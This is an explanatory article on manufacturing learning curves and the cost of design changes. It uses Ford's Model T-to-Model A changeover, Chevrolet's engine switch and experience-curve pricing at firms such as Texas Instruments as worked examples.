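# The tradeoff between changing a design and cutting its cost through production experience

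## Learning curves and what a design change does to them

In manufacturing, a learning curve is the fall in labour or manufacturing cost per unit as a factory makes more of the same standard product. American aircraft makers noticed the pattern in the 1920s and planned wartime production around it, and engineers have since found it in oil refining and machine maintenance. The curve depends on repetition, so a design change threatens it. In *Limits of the learning curve*, Abernathy and Wayne (1974) argued from the history of Ford's Model T that a company cannot cut costs steeply and innovate rapidly at the same time. In their view, low cost requires a design freeze, a decision to stop changing the product so that tools, suppliers and workers can adapt to it, and each later innovation undoes some of what the factory has learned.

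How much of the cost reduction from production experience is lost when a design changes varies a great deal with the kind of change, the kind of work and the number of units still to be built. One formula includes all three factors.

### The formula

The standard learning curve is a power law:

cost of unit n = cost of unit 1 × n^(−b)

Here n is the number of units made since production began, up to and including this one. This cumulative output is the usual measure of experience. The exponent b sets how steeply cost falls, and practitioners normally express it through the progress ratio, the share of unit cost that remains after cumulative output doubles. On an 85% curve, each doubling cuts unit cost by 15%, and b is 0.2345 because 2^(−0.2345) = 0.85.

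If unit 1 takes 100 hours on such a curve, unit 2 takes 85, unit 4 about 72, unit 50 about 40 and unit 1,000 about 20. About 60 of the 80 hours saved come in the first 50 units, and the other 20 come over the next 950. A factory far down the curve can slip back hundreds of units and add only a few hours to each unit it makes, but the added hours are large if it slips back nearly to the beginning.

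A learning curve's steepness depends on whether people or machines set the pace of the work. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (1964), a Harvard Business Review article written to persuade managers outside the aircraft industry, gives a rule of thumb based on how direct labour is split between assembly and machine work. When three-quarters is assembly, as in airframes, the curve is usually about 80%. An even split gives about 85%, and one-quarter assembly gives about 90%. The reasoning is that most of the improvement comes from people learning, so the curve is flatter when machines do more of the work.

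### Learning curve and experience curve

The experience curve is broader and looser. It is the fall in a product line's total cost as its volume accumulates, including the effect of any design changes made along the way. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, named it in 1966. The firm's founder, Bruce Henderson, wrote in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* that the name was chosen to distinguish it from the learning curve, which he said covered only direct labour and reduced labour hours by 10 to 15% with each doubling of accumulated volume. BCG put the decline on the experience curve at 20 to 30% per doubling, and included research, advertising, sales expense and overhead in the total. The evidence was weaker than the claim, because by Henderson's account BCG based the concept on semiconductor prices, set against the whole industry's accumulated output, and prices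 can fall because competition squeezes margins as well as because factories improve.

The distinction matters because the experience curve includes the effects of design changes. The first fluid catalytic cracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels, was built in 1942. By 1955, according to *Profit from the Learning Curve*, a plant of the same capacity needed about a third of the steel and a third of the investment in constant dollars. Plotted against the industry's cumulative capacity, that is a slope of about 80%, the same as for airframes, though the line runs through only two points. The builders were not repeating a design, and the article attributes most of the decline to better knowledge of what to build and a much smaller part to better tools for building it.

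An experience curve that keeps falling through several redesigns therefore neither refutes nor confirms Abernathy and Wayne's thesis. The redesigns may have produced the fall even if the factories lost some of their skill with each one. Directly measuring a loss of learning requires labour or manufacturing costs for a single product and the dates on which its design changed, which few industries publish. Much of the later argument about whether innovation and cost reduction conflict comes from people confusing experience curves with the learning curves of single products.

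### Where the savings come from

Unit costs fall with production experience for several reasons, although the phrase "learning curve" suggests workers getting faster. Toolmakers also devise better jigs and fixtures, planners find better methods and sequences, suppliers start to deliver the right parts on time, and engineers alter the product to make it easier to build. The aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright showed in a 1936 paper that airframe costs fell with cumulative output. He offered three explanations for the fall and, as Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, avoided the phrase "learning curve."

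*Trouble With the Curve* (Johnstone, 2025) gives rough estimates of how much each source contributes to the overall cost improvement. Operators' own learning accounts for 22%, tooling for 34%, and engineering changes that assist production for 23%. Johnstone does not itemise the remaining 21%. He is a cost estimator at Lockheed Martin who has worked on the F-16 and F-35 fighters, and he takes the figures from *Productivity comparisons with the USA* (Jefferson, 1981). Jefferson worked at British Aerospace and drew on experience of airframe manufacture. The figures are from one industry more than forty years ago, and there is no reason to expect the same split in a chip plant.

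These figures are rough, but they complicate the claim that low cost needs a fixed design. Close to a quarter of the improvement came from engineering changes, which are alterations to a product already in production that add, remove or modify tasks. If the shares apply along the whole example curve and simply add up, which is a crude assumption, a factory that froze its design completely at unit 1 would give up 23% of the 80 hours saved, and unit 1,000 would take about 38 hours instead of 20. Because some design changes are a source of learning, a sensible freeze lets through the ones that make the product easier to build. It stops changes made to improve the product for its buyer, or holds them back for a new model.

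The number of units produced is an incomplete measure of experience. In *Behind the Learning Curve*, Adler and Clark (1991) modelled productivity in two manufacturing departments of an electronic equipment company, including engineering changes and workforce training as variables alongside cumulative output.

### Setback and recovery

Design changes are routine in long production runs. Johnstone writes that a long-running aircraft programme may go through seven or eight major design changes before its first break in production, if it ever has one. On a chart of labour hours, each change appears as a sudden rise followed by a quick decline towards the old line. People in the aircraft industry called this shape a scallop.

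Estimators express the size of the rise as a setback, the share of cumulative output that the change cancels. What is left is the retained experience. In Johnstone's example, unit 1 takes 100 hours and a factory has built 1,000 units on an 85% curve. Without a change, unit 1,001 would take 19.8 hours. A 50% setback cancels 500 units, so the factory builds unit 1,001 as if it were unit 501, and it takes 23.3 hours, a rise of just under 18%. (Johnstone rounds to 20 and 24 hours and so reports 20%. The exponent he prints, −0.32193, belongs to an 80% curve and would give 10.8 hours for unit 1,001, but his results fit 85%.)

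The same event looks much smaller on another common measure. George Anderlohr's 1960s method for costing gaps in production compares the hours lost with the hours saved since unit 1. In Johnstone's rounded figures, learning had cut the factory's time from 100 hours to 20, and the factory has now lost 4 of those 80 hours, or 5%. The same scallop can therefore be described as destroying half the learning or a twentieth of it, so anyone publishing a figure needs to name the measure.

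The size of the setback is disputed. Charles Teplitz, in *The Learning Curve Deskbook* (1991), held that the changed portion of the task goes all the way back to unit 1. Johnstone thinks this is too pessimistic because it treats learning as mainly the operator's muscle memory. His example is a wiring harness that engineers move to another spot in the same equipment bay. The worker has to learn the new location but already knows how to route a harness through a hole, clamp it and connect it, and the tools and suppliers may not change. In Johnstone's experience, the cost records of past changes rarely show a return to unit 1, even for added work.

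He does not publish those records, and his table of setbacks, which runs from a new weapons system or design concept down to minimal structural revisions, has placeholders instead of percentages. The case against Teplitz therefore rests on a plausible mechanism and the judgement of one practitioner, though one with a long career. The mechanism is consistent with Jefferson's shares: if operators supply only 22% of the improvement, a change that disturbs only the operators should not cancel all of it. For the largest changes, *Profit from the Learning Curve* is closer to Teplitz. It says that when a factory switches to a new model, the labour required returns to what the first unit of the previous model took, provided the two models are of similar type.

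Johnstone's method splits a change into the tasks it adds, removes and rearranges, and applies a setback only to the added and rearranged ones. A small experiment in *Quantifying the impact of product changes on manufacturing performance* (Dooper, Etman and Alblas, 2022) gives this some support. Eight people each built a Lego machine five times and then switched to a second version. Four began with the simpler version and four with the more complex one, which was mostly the simple machine with parts added. Assembly time jumped significantly more when people moved from simple to complex than when they moved from complex to simple. Practice on one machine also shortened the time for the other when people started with the complex machine, but not the other way round. These results are only suggestive, because the groups were small and the experiment did not control for earlier experience with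 Lego. Part of the jump may also be extra work, since the complex machine has more pieces to fit.

Johnstone applies his method to a hypothetical change to an aircraft's forward equipment bay. The change adds two antennas, removes an old one, and moves some systems and harnesses. About 70% of the 60-hour job stays the same. An estimate that ignored lost learning would also put the new version at 60 hours, and so would show no added cost. Johnstone then applies a 75% setback to the added and rearranged work. Over the next 300 units, the bay takes 58 hours per unit instead of 51, an increase of 13.5%, or 2,055 hours in total.

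How cost recovers after the jump depends on a second assumption, for which the industry uses two conventions. In what Johnstone calls asymptotic recovery, probably the more common convention, the factory stays a fixed number of units behind permanently. If a change at unit 100 sends cost back to the level of unit 20, the next units cost what units 21, 22 and 23 cost, and unit 1,000 costs what unit 920 would have. The gap in cost becomes too small to see on a chart, but it never closes. The other convention, straight-line recovery, starts with a larger setback. The estimator divides the unit number by ten, a 90% setback regardless of the change, and then draws a straight line back to the original curve. Cost might rejoin that curve after 40 units for a minor change or 200 for an extensive one, and it follows the curve from then on.

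The two conventions differ on whether a design change raises cost permanently. Asymptotic recovery follows from assuming that the factory relearns at the same rate as before. If it relearns faster, as people often do with half-familiar work, the new curve meets the old one. Johnstone describes an intermediate formula by Edward Cochran, from 1968, that has this effect. After a 50-unit setback at unit 100, cost returns to the old curve by unit 300, where ordinary asymptotic recovery would still leave it 4% above that curve. Neither convention is a measured law, since estimators chose them partly for convenience and partly because they must defend the numbers in contract negotiations.

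### When a single change pays for itself

A setback is worth accepting if the new design is cheap enough to make up for it. The calculation below is original to this reference and uses only the formula and Johnstone's definition of setback.

Let C be the cost of the next unit of the old design, and let the new design be cheaper by a fraction g, meaning that a factory with equal experience of both would build the new one for (1 − g) × C. A setback s on all the work multiplies the cost by (1 − s)^(−b). The first unit of the new design then costs (1 − g) × C × (1 − s)^(−b), which equals C when

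g = 1 − (1 − s)^b

A 50% setback cancels one doubling of cumulative production, so on an 85% curve the new design must be 15% cheaper to make up for the 15% that the last doubling saved. A 90% setback requires a 42% reduction. A full return to unit 1 after 1,000 units requires an 80% reduction, which almost no redesign could achieve.

Most changes leave part of the product alone, so a new design can break even with a much smaller saving. If the 90% setback affects only 30% of the work, overall cost rises by about 21%, and a design that is 18% cheaper breaks even.

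These figures are a harsh test because they apply only to the first unit, before the factory starts to relearn. The table also shows the saving needed to break even over the next 1,000 units combined, assuming asymptotic recovery on the same 85% curve.

| Effect of a change made after unit 1,000 | Saving needed on the first changed unit | Saving needed over the next 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 50% setback on all work | 15% | 10% |
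| 90% setback on all work | 42% | 23% |
| Full return to unit 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 90% setback on 30% of the work | 18% | 8% |

The length of the production run matters most when a design change causes a large setback. A full reset is worthwhile with a 30% saving if the company expects to make another thousand units, and with a smaller saving if it expects to make more, even though the change looks hopeless on the first unit. This assumes one change followed by an uninterrupted run. The calculation is different if the company redesigns again before it has recovered.

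The dispute between Teplitz and Johnstone also matters more the longer a product has been in production. For a percentage setback, the saving needed on the first unit is the same whether the factory has made a hundred units or a million. For a return to unit 1, it rises from 66% after 100 units to 80% after 1,000 and 88% after 10,000. A product therefore becomes steadily harder to alter as production continues if Teplitz is right about the kind of change involved, but not necessarily if Johnstone is.

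The steeper the learning curve, the more a new design must save to offset a setback. With the slopes from *Profit from the Learning Curve*, a design must be 52% cheaper to offset a 90% setback in assembly-heavy work on an 80% curve, but only 30% cheaper in machine-heavy work on a 90% curve. Highly automated factories are often the most reluctant to attempt a redesign, even though it should be easier for them by this test. They are reluctant because of a cost that the formula leaves out.

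### Three costs of change

The setback measures relearning, which is the extra hours, scrap and rework while people, methods and suppliers adjust to the new design. Relearning raises the unit cost, but this effect fades as more units are produced.

Changeover cost is the value of the tools that a company writes off or rebuilds, plus the output it loses while the factory switches designs. Much of it comes from dedicated tooling, meaning machines and fixtures built for one design, which is cheap per unit while the design lasts but hard to reuse afterwards. A company pays this cost once, even if its workers relearn instantly. Johnstone notes that changes to the manufacturing process usually need large one-off spending on tools and facilities, and that most customers refuse to pay for it unless the savings come soon. In the calculation above, a changeover costing 5% of what the old design would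 have cost over the next 1,000 units raises the required saving for a 50% setback from 10% to about 14%. Automation tends to flatten the learning curve and increase tooling costs, so more of the cost of a design change comes from changeover and less from relearning.

A company that leaves its design alone can also lose its ability to innovate. After years of making one product cheaper, it may have fitted its machines, its engineers' skills and its suppliers' contracts so closely to that product that it can no longer develop a different one quickly. Records of hours per unit don't show this loss, which becomes visible only when buyers want something else. By then the company must pay for the relearning and the changeover together, in a hurry and while its sales are falling.

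## Ford's Model T and the change to the Model A

Ford introduced the Model T in October 1908 and stopped making it in May 1927, after building more than fifteen million. The car is Abernathy and Wayne's main example. Ford kept one basic design throughout, cut the price by more than two-thirds, and then had to close its factories to replace the car.

### How the car became cheap

From 1909 Ford made only the Model T, so it could buy machines that were useful only for making that car. *How Ford built “an efficiency engine” around the Model T* (Potter, 2025) reports that the first Model T factory, on Piquette Avenue in Detroit, had mostly general-purpose machine tools. After moving to the larger Highland Park plant in 1910, Ford bought or built dozens of specialized machines, including one that painted wheels automatically and another that drilled holes in the cylinder block. These made parts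 more cheaply, and less skilled workers could run them. By 1914 Highland Park had 15,000 machine tools, packed tightly in the order of the operations.

The moving assembly line followed in 1913. Ford began with the flywheel magneto, which generated current for the ignition. One worker at a bench had needed about 20 minutes to assemble it. When each worker did a single step and slid the part to the next worker, the time fell to just over 13 minutes, and within a year to five. Engine assembly time fell from 594 minutes to 226. Chassis assembly took 12.5 hours in August 1913, about three hours by October and 93 minutes by the following April.

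In 1914 Ford made 260,722 cars with 13,000 employees, while all other American car makers together made 286,770 with 66,350 (Eli, Hausman and Rhode 2025, *The Model T*). Ford made about 20 cars per employee, compared with about four for the others. The comparison is imperfect because companies differed in how many parts they bought from outside suppliers, whose workers are not counted.

In the 1920s Ford took over more of its suppliers' work. At its River Rouge complex outside Detroit it made its own steel and glass, and it bought mines and forests to supply the plant. Abernathy and Wayne report that the time materials spent in production fell from 21 days to 14 and then to 4, so the company had less money tied up in stock. Labour hours per 1,000 pounds of car fell by about 60%.

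### Testing the 85% curve

Abernathy and Wayne plotted the Model T's price in 1958 dollars against its cumulative output and found an 85% curve, meaning that the price fell 15% with each doubling of cumulative output. It fell from about $3,000 to under $900. This is an experience curve, although their article's title uses the term "learning curve", because they used price and the car's design changed over the period. On an 85% curve, a fall to 30% of the starting price takes about 7.4 doublings, or a 170-fold increase in cumulative output.

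Ford's production was more than enough for that. According to Eli and colleagues, the company built 10,660 Model Ts in the first year, 170,211 in 1913, more than 900,000 in 1920 and more than 2 million in 1923. (Potter gives sales of 248,000 for 1913; the two probably count different twelve-month periods.) Multiplying the first year's output by 170 gives about 1.8 million cars. If production grew at a steady rate between the years with published figures, Ford's cumulative output reached that number in about 1917, ten years before it stopped making the car.

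The Model T's price did not closely follow a steady 85% slope. Eli and colleagues report that the real price of the touring model fell by roughly half between 1909 and 1915 and by half again between 1915 and 1921. On the same interpolation, Ford had built about 0.9 million Model Ts by the end of 1915 and about 5 million by the end of 1921. The first halving took more than six doublings of cumulative production, which implies a slope of about 90%, while the second took only two and a half, which implies about 76%. The slope averages 86% over the whole period, close to Abernathy and Wayne's figure.

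Inflation accounts for much of the difference. In the first period Ford halved the price in current dollars. By 1916 it had fallen to $360, and most of the later fall in real terms came about because prices in general rose around the First World War and Ford's did not keep up. Holding a price steady while wages and material costs rise may reflect a thinner profit margin as well as a more efficient factory.

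Companies with much less production experience than Ford also cut their prices sharply between 1914 and 1918, although competition from the Model T may have been one of the reasons. In *Quality-Adjusted Prices for the American Automobile Industry*, Raff and Trajtenberg (1996) collected prices and specifications for more than 11,000 car models offered between 1906 and 1940. The average real price fell by almost half between 1914 and 1918, but cars on the market had also become smaller. Ford offered few models and the sample was not weighted by sales, so Ford was a tiny part of it, and Raff and Trajtenberg warn against crediting Ford with the fall.

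Raff and Trajtenberg also try to separate cheaper manufacture from better design, which a plain price curve cannot do. They estimate how a car's price depends on attributes such as its size and engine, then follow the price of a car whose attributes stay the same. They attribute a fall in that price to manufacturing economies and changes in the attributes to design improvement, a division they call crude.

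Even a perfect record of Ford's costs would not separate the effect of experience from the effects of scale and invention. Annual output rose nearly 190-fold between the first year and 1923, so the company could spread the cost of dedicated presses and tools over far more cars. Ford also cut chassis assembly time by 88% between August 1913 and April 1914 by inventing a new way to assemble cars. On an 85% curve, that reduction would take almost 13 doublings of cumulative output, but Ford's cumulative output rose by only about half in those eight months. Years of production may have prepared the engineers to devise the assembly line, but its savings did not come from repeating the old job.

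A design change may make experience with particular parts useless, but the manufacturer can still use inventions such as the moving assembly line, and it regains the savings from scale as soon as the new model sells in similar numbers. To the extent that scale and invention made the Model T cheap, Ford had less to lose by replacing it than the 85% curve suggests.

### A fixed design that kept changing

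Ford never completely froze the Model T's design. Its engineers simplified the axle housing, replaced brass lamps and carburettors with iron and steel ones, and combined forged parts with other components. At Ford's production volumes, small design changes were worth studying carefully. Potter cites an estimate that removing a single forged bracket from the roughly 200,000 cars built in 1914 saved 1.2 million screws and, if each bracket took one minute to fit, more than 3,300 hours of labour.

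Some of the changes made the car worse. Potter describes the original water pump as extraneous, but according to Invention & Technology's *Unplanned Obsolescence*, the system that replaced it in 1909 cooled the engine far less efficiently. Over the model's life, the chassis grew from 900 to 1,272 pounds and the engine's output fell from 22 to 20 horsepower. Ford changed the car's appearance substantially in 1917 and again in 1926. Most of the many smaller changes were meant to speed production or cut costs, and few were meant to attract buyers. This is roughly the selective freeze that the cost breakdown for aircraft would support.

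Most of the features that Ford did leave unchanged were ones that drivers noticed. By 1916 almost every other American car had an electrical system for starting, ignition and lighting. Ford first offered an electric starter in 1919, as an option, and made it standard in 1926. It also kept the old braking arrangement and a two-speed planetary transmission, which other American makers had abandoned by 1913. *Unplanned Obsolescence* says these features survived because the mass-production methods of 1913 and 1914 made fundamental changes extremely difficult.

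Henry Ford's attachment to the Model T may also have caused some of the rigidity that Abernathy and Wayne blame on the pursuit of low cost. In January 1913, before the moving assembly line existed, he told a Detroit newspaper that the car was "the acme of motor car perfection." He also refused some changes that a company concerned only with cutting costs would have made. He kept the planetary transmission, which cost more to build than the ordinary sliding-gear type, and never adopted the stamped steel wheels available from 1913, which were better and much cheaper.

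### The decline of the Model T

The strategy worked for more than a decade. Ford had about 60% of the American car and truck market in 1921, according to a later account by Alfred Sloan, who ran its rival General Motors (GM). Chevrolet, GM's low-priced make, had about 4%, and Sloan thought competing with Ford head-on would have been suicidal. By 1926, half of all cars on American roads were Fords.

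Buyers then began to want closed cars, but Ford had designed the Model T as a light, open car. Closed bodies and other additions made it 25% heavier by 1925, according to Abernathy and Wayne, and in 1926 manufacturing cost reached as much as 93% of list price. Dealers also took a share of that price, so Ford probably earned little or nothing on the worst-affected models. Ford had relied mainly on price cuts to win customers, and it now had almost no room to cut further.

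*When GM met Austin* (Scott, 2021) reports that Ford's share had fallen to 39.4% by 1925, against 15.3% for GM as a whole. A lower chassis, new colours and a nickel-plated radiator shell on some bodies did little for sales in 1926. *Tin Lizzie's Last Stand*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, reports that Chevrolet outsold Ford by more than two to one in 1927, though Ford's factories were closed for much of that year.

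### The shutdown of 1927

Histories give the length of the shutdown as three months, six months or a year, largely because they start and end their counts at different points. Ford ended Model T production on May 27, 1927 and began producing the Model A on October 20, just under five months later, according to Hagley, a museum and library of business history. In its caption to the photograph *Ford Model A Tudor on Assembly Line, Ford Rouge Plant, Dearborn, Michigan*, The Henry Ford museum says the factories were idle for six months, although the photograph shows a Model A on the line on October 21. Six months is about the time from the last Model T to the Model A's public introduction in December.

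Ford's press page gives a three-month shutdown and dates the start of production to October 27. This may apply only to the River Rouge plant, if some work continued there into the summer. Abernathy and Wayne's figure of a year fits only if it includes the ramp-up. According to Automobile and American Life (2019), a motoring-history blog, Ford built 713,528 cars in 1928, compared with Chevrolet's 786,670, and recovered to about 1.7 million in 1929.

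Abernathy and Wayne put Ford's loss at $200 million. They report that the company replaced 15,000 machine tools, rebuilt another 25,000 and laid off 60,000 workers in Detroit. The loss appears smaller in contemporary accounts. Using figures that Ford had filed with the state of Massachusetts, Time (1929) reported that the company's surplus, its accumulated profits, fell by $72.2 million in 1928, after an indicated loss of about $42 million in 1927.

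The two losses add up to about $114 million, and accounting may explain the gap between that and $200 million. New machines enter a company's books as assets and reduce its surplus only gradually as they wear out, so money spent on tools in 1927 would not all appear as a loss by the end of 1928. The surplus also leaves out the profits that Ford would have made if it had kept producing. WardsAuto, a trade publication, repeats a report that the changeover cost $1 million a day in lost sales, but the lost profit would have been smaller because Ford did not have to pay for materials for the cars it did not build.

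### How much of the loss was relearning

Replacing the tools and going months without production were changeover costs. Such costs must account for almost all of the 1927 loss, because Ford built few Model As before the year ended.

The stoppage also lasted longer because Ford had no successor to the Model T ready. According to WardsAuto, Ford closed the factories before it had developed the new car, so they stood idle during design work that a company used to changing its models could have done while still selling the old one. The lack of a successor had also already driven customers to Chevrolet.

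Relearning would show up mainly in 1928, when Ford was producing the Model A in quantity but slowly. The setback formula gives a rough idea of its size. Ford had built 15 million Model Ts. Suppose that the last ones cost $300 each to make (a guess based on a price of $260 for the cheapest body and more for the others), that an equally experienced factory could have built the Model A for the same amount, and that an 85% curve applies to all the work.

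| Effect of the change on experience | Average extra cost per car in 1928 | Extra cost for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% setback | $49 | $35 million |
| 90% setback | $190 | $136 million |
| Full return to unit 1 | $500 | $357 million |

A full return to unit 1 is not credible. Ford's surplus fell by $72 million in 1928, so the company would have had to earn about $285 million before the cost of relearning, or $400 on each car that cost $300 to make. Even a 90% setback implies a profit before relearning of about $90 per car, in a year when Ford built about a third as many cars as in 1923 and had to spread its fixed costs over them. Relearning therefore probably cost well under the $136 million implied by a 90% setback. A 50% setback would explain about half of the 1928 loss, and idle capacity could account for the rest.

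The estimate is rough. It ignores Ford's income from trucks, parts and foreign subsidiaries, and the Model A was more advanced, so it would have cost more to build anyway. The 85% slope also includes the effects of scale and invention, so it probably exaggerates how much workers and engineers had to relearn. Most of these corrections would reduce the estimated effect of relearning. On this evidence, the changeover and the lack of a ready successor hurt Ford more than the loss of production experience did.

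Ford also recovered fairly quickly. By March 1929, according to Time, it was making about 180,000 cars a month, compared with Chevrolet's 140,000. Ford eventually built more than 4.8 million Model As.

### How Chevrolet changed its engine

Soon afterwards, Chevrolet replaced its four-cylinder engine with a six, making the change in two steps. According to Autos.ca, William Knudsen, a former Ford production manager who ran Chevrolet, decided that a new car and a new engine would be too much for one year. The 1928 model therefore had a longer chassis but kept the old engine. For the 1929 model, the six fitted into the extra space after Chevrolet removed a fan shroud and recessed the panel behind the engine, according to *Reinventing the Low-Price Field* from Mac's Motor City Garage.

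The change was spread over two model years, but buyers hardly had to wait. Time reported the start of production of the new models late in 1928, after Chevrolet had built five million four-cylinder cars. Dealers were to have cars from December 15 and customers from January 1. Three of the new models cost the same as their four-cylinder predecessors.

By the setback formula, this method saves little relearning. If a factory changes its chassis one year and its engine the next, its workers have roughly as much new work to learn as if both had changed together. The savings come from an easier changeover, since Chevrolet could keep selling cars throughout and its engineers had fewer new problems to deal with at once. Chevrolet's change was also smaller than Ford's, since the Model A was an entirely new car, so comparing the two episodes does not isolate the effect of the companies' different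 methods.

GM had arranged its factories to make such changes easier. It relied more than Ford on general-purpose machine tools, which it adapted to each model with jigs and fixtures, and it built its makes from a limited number of chassis sizes and body types. Oxford University Press (2009) calls this system "flexible mass production." GM could keep making shared parts in large numbers while it changed the visible parts of each car. Assembly Magazine quotes Daniel Raff, the co-author of the price study, as arguing that "only the manufacturing behind it made the marketing shift possible," although annual model changes are usually remembered as a marketing idea.

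Despite GM's flexibility, Chevrolet roughly matched Ford's unit costs in 1926 or 1927, according to an estimate by Raff that Eli and colleagues cite. Chevrolet had made at most a third as many cars as Ford by then. If cost depended only on a company's own cumulative output, Chevrolet's unit costs would have been at least 29% higher than Ford's on an 85% curve. It evidently made up the difference in other ways, such as sharing parts with other GM makes and adopting methods that Ford had pioneered.

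### Abernathy and Wayne's thesis

Abernathy and Wayne begin their explanation of the Ford case with the steps that make a standard product cheap. To move quickly down the learning curve, a company fixes the design, builds larger plants, buys dedicated tools, takes over its suppliers' work and divides jobs into small repeated tasks. Each step lowers cost but also ties the company more closely to its existing product. The result, they write, is "a reduced ability to make innovative changes" and to respond to those of competitors.

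Abernathy and Wayne supported their argument by counting Ford's innovations and rating them by importance. They concluded that product innovation declined as the company specialised. They also drew on shorter cases on Douglas Aircraft, IBM and television picture tubes. Abernathy developed the idea in *The Productivity Dilemma* (1978), where he followed the American car industry over a longer period and argued that plants lose the capacity for major innovation as they become more productive.

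The Model T supports part of this argument. Ford kept outdated features for years after competitors had dropped them, and its eventual change to the Model A was slow and expensive. But a count of one company's innovations is not enough to separate the effect of its strategy from that of Henry Ford's stubbornness, or from the tendency of any product to change less once its basic form has settled.

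The rest of the industry fits the thesis less well. In Raff and Trajtenberg's data, the average manufacturer offered about 5 body models in the 1910s, nearly 8 in the 1920s and more than 18 in the 1930s. Real prices mostly continued to fall after 1918, though more slowly than before. Companies therefore offered more variety at lower prices. The number of manufacturers was shrinking, and the survivors' larger scale may have offset some of the cost of that variety.

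The loss Ford took in changing to the Model A does not show that its strategy was wrong. Spread over 15 million Model Ts, the $200 million loss comes to about $13 a car, or 5% of the final price of the cheapest version. The company had a surplus of $583 million at the end of 1928. A more cautious strategy, with regular redesigns throughout the 1910s, might have cost it more than $200 million in lost sales and higher unit costs. A better criticism is that Ford kept the design too long. By 1926 the car had lost much of its appeal and most of its profit margin, and further price cuts could not win buyers back.

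The long-term damage is also uncertain. Ford's market share had recovered to about 42% by 1930, slightly above its 1925 level. Hounshell (1999) records in *Assets, Organizations, Strategies, and Traditions* that it later fell to below 20% by 1941. In his account, Ford came out of the Second World War with feuding managers, poor accounting and worn-out plant, which makes it hard to blame the Model T's production system for the whole decline.

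Abernathy and Wayne proposed two remedies for companies that want low costs without losing the ability to innovate. The first is to make major product changes periodically, before a crisis forces them. Ford would have written off tools more often but had fewer to replace each time. Highland Park had 15,000 machine tools in 1914, while the change to the Model A involved 40,000. Ford's engineers and suppliers would also have had practice in launching a new car, which they had not done for nineteen years before the Model A.

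Their second remedy is to make new products in separate plants. Ford could then have kept selling the Model T while it worked through the Model A's early problems in another factory. This would have avoided much of the lost production, but Ford would have needed a second set of equipment, and both factories would have run at lower volume for a time. Ford could have afforded this better than all but a few companies of the period, because it had a surplus of nearly $700 million before the changeover.

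## Companies that built strategy on the experience curve

Ford cut prices and built up volume for years before anyone plotted one against the other. In the late 1960s Bruce Henderson's firm, BCG, turned the pattern into general advice. It argued that cost falls as cumulative output grows, so a company should cut its price early, win market share and stay ahead of its rivals. Michel Baudin, who writes on manufacturing, recalls that Henderson used the Model T as one of his examples.

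### The case for cutting prices early

Henderson was interested in how competitors' costs compared. Suppose every company in an industry follows the same curve, and cost falls 25% with each doubling of cumulative output. A company that has made twice as many units as its rival has costs 25% lower, and one that has made four times as many has costs 44% lower. The company with the largest share of sales adds the most experience each year. BCG argued in 1968 that competitors' costs would fall in parallel as long as their shares stayed the same and their histories were similar.

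Henderson warned market leaders in 1974 against holding their prices while their costs fell, in an essay on price stability in BCG's *Perspectives* series on *The Experience Curve*. The resulting wide profit margin attracts new companies. They start with high costs, but they have made so few units that their cumulative output doubles quickly, and their costs fall faster than the leader's. If they pass the savings on to buyers, they grow faster still and can eventually undercut the leader. Henderson recommended lowering prices in step with costs, far enough that no competitor could grow faster than the market.

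A bolder version sets the price below today's cost in the expectation that volume will bring the cost down. StrategyU's *The experience curve*, a blog post on the history of the idea, calls pricing ahead of the curve BCG's central prescription. The early losses are an investment, and recovering them takes longer if the design has to change. Suppose a company has made 100,000 units, the next one costs $100, and unit cost falls 25% with each doubling of cumulative output. If the company sets its price at $75, it loses about $1 million before unit cost reaches $75 at unit 200,000, and it earns the loss back by about unit 330,000. If it has to change the design at unit 200,000 and suffers a 50% setback, unit cost returns to $100, the company loses another $1 million, and it breaks even only at about unit 500,000.

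The experience curve includes redesigns, but Henderson's strategy depends on one company's advantage over its rivals. When a new design makes old experience useless, the industry's costs can keep falling while the leader loses that advantage. BCG's advice therefore assumed either that the product would remain stable or that experience would carry over to the next product and be hard for rivals to acquire.

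The strategy also assumed that a company could pay for rapid growth. *Experience curves as a planning tool* (Robinson, 1982) describes how the electronics company RCA set out to raise its share of the mainframe computer market from 3.2% to 10% in five years. Computer makers leased their machines to customers, so growth tied up a lot of money. Robinson cites an estimate that RCA would have needed $95 million of new capital in the first year, rising to $475 million in the last. The whole company could raise about $120 million a year, and RCA gave up the attempt.

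Price cuts did sometimes win market share. Black and Decker cut its chain-saw prices by 36% in 1974 and, by Robinson's account, gained 20 percentage points of the American market. But companies also began to set prices by the curve, which made prices an even poorer guide to costs. Baudin plotted the prices that a Japanese electronics manufacturer offered to pay for increasing quantities of a chip and found that they lay exactly on a straight line on logarithmic scales. The manufacturer had evidently used the curve to decide what it would pay.

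### Texas Instruments

Texas Instruments, a Dallas semiconductor maker, took price cutting into three consumer markets. It stayed in calculators, left digital watches in 1981 and left home computers in 1983 after losing more than $500 million.

TI had only supplied parts to calculator makers before it announced the Datamath in April 1972 at a suggested price of $149.95 (Centre for Computing History, *TI-2500 Datamath Calculator*). When the machine went on sale in September, the price was $119.95 (Computer History Museum, *Datamath 2500 calculator, TI, 1972*). Bowmar, for a few years the world's largest calculator vendor, had listed its 901B at $240. By 1974 prices were plunging and TI had overtaken Bowmar (IEEE Spectrum, *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame*). Robinson reports that TI cut its calculator prices by 42% in 1972 and held over 65% of the market by 1978. Annual sales of consumer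 calculators grew from 2 million in 1972 to 20 million in 1974.

A design change gave TI its chance in calculators. In the late 1960s, assembly labour made up most of a calculator's cost, and Japanese companies such as Sharp and Casio controlled the market. Integrated circuits then replaced many of the separate components, which removed much of the assembly work and made skill at assembly less valuable. TI had experience in chips, which mattered most for a few years.

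The advantage faded as chips became cheap. If a chip makes up half of a product's cost and then becomes 90% cheaper, it accounts for only 9% of the new total. A 25% fall in the chip's cost would originally have made the product 12.5% cheaper, but now makes it only about 2% cheaper. Robinson saw this happening in calculators, where labour and distribution were becoming important again. Prices were falling faster than costs, and he thought TI was prepared to accept heavy losses to keep the market.

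Late in 1981, Time reported in *Products fizzle and profits plummet at Texas Instruments* that Hewlett-Packard was competing strongly with TI in expensive calculators and that Japanese companies had taken over the market for cheap ones. TI's strategy gradually stopped working because rivals competed on costs that TI could no longer control through its experience with chips. None of these accounts cites falling demand as a cause. TI kept making calculators but later built the business on sales to schools, as ProMarket describes.

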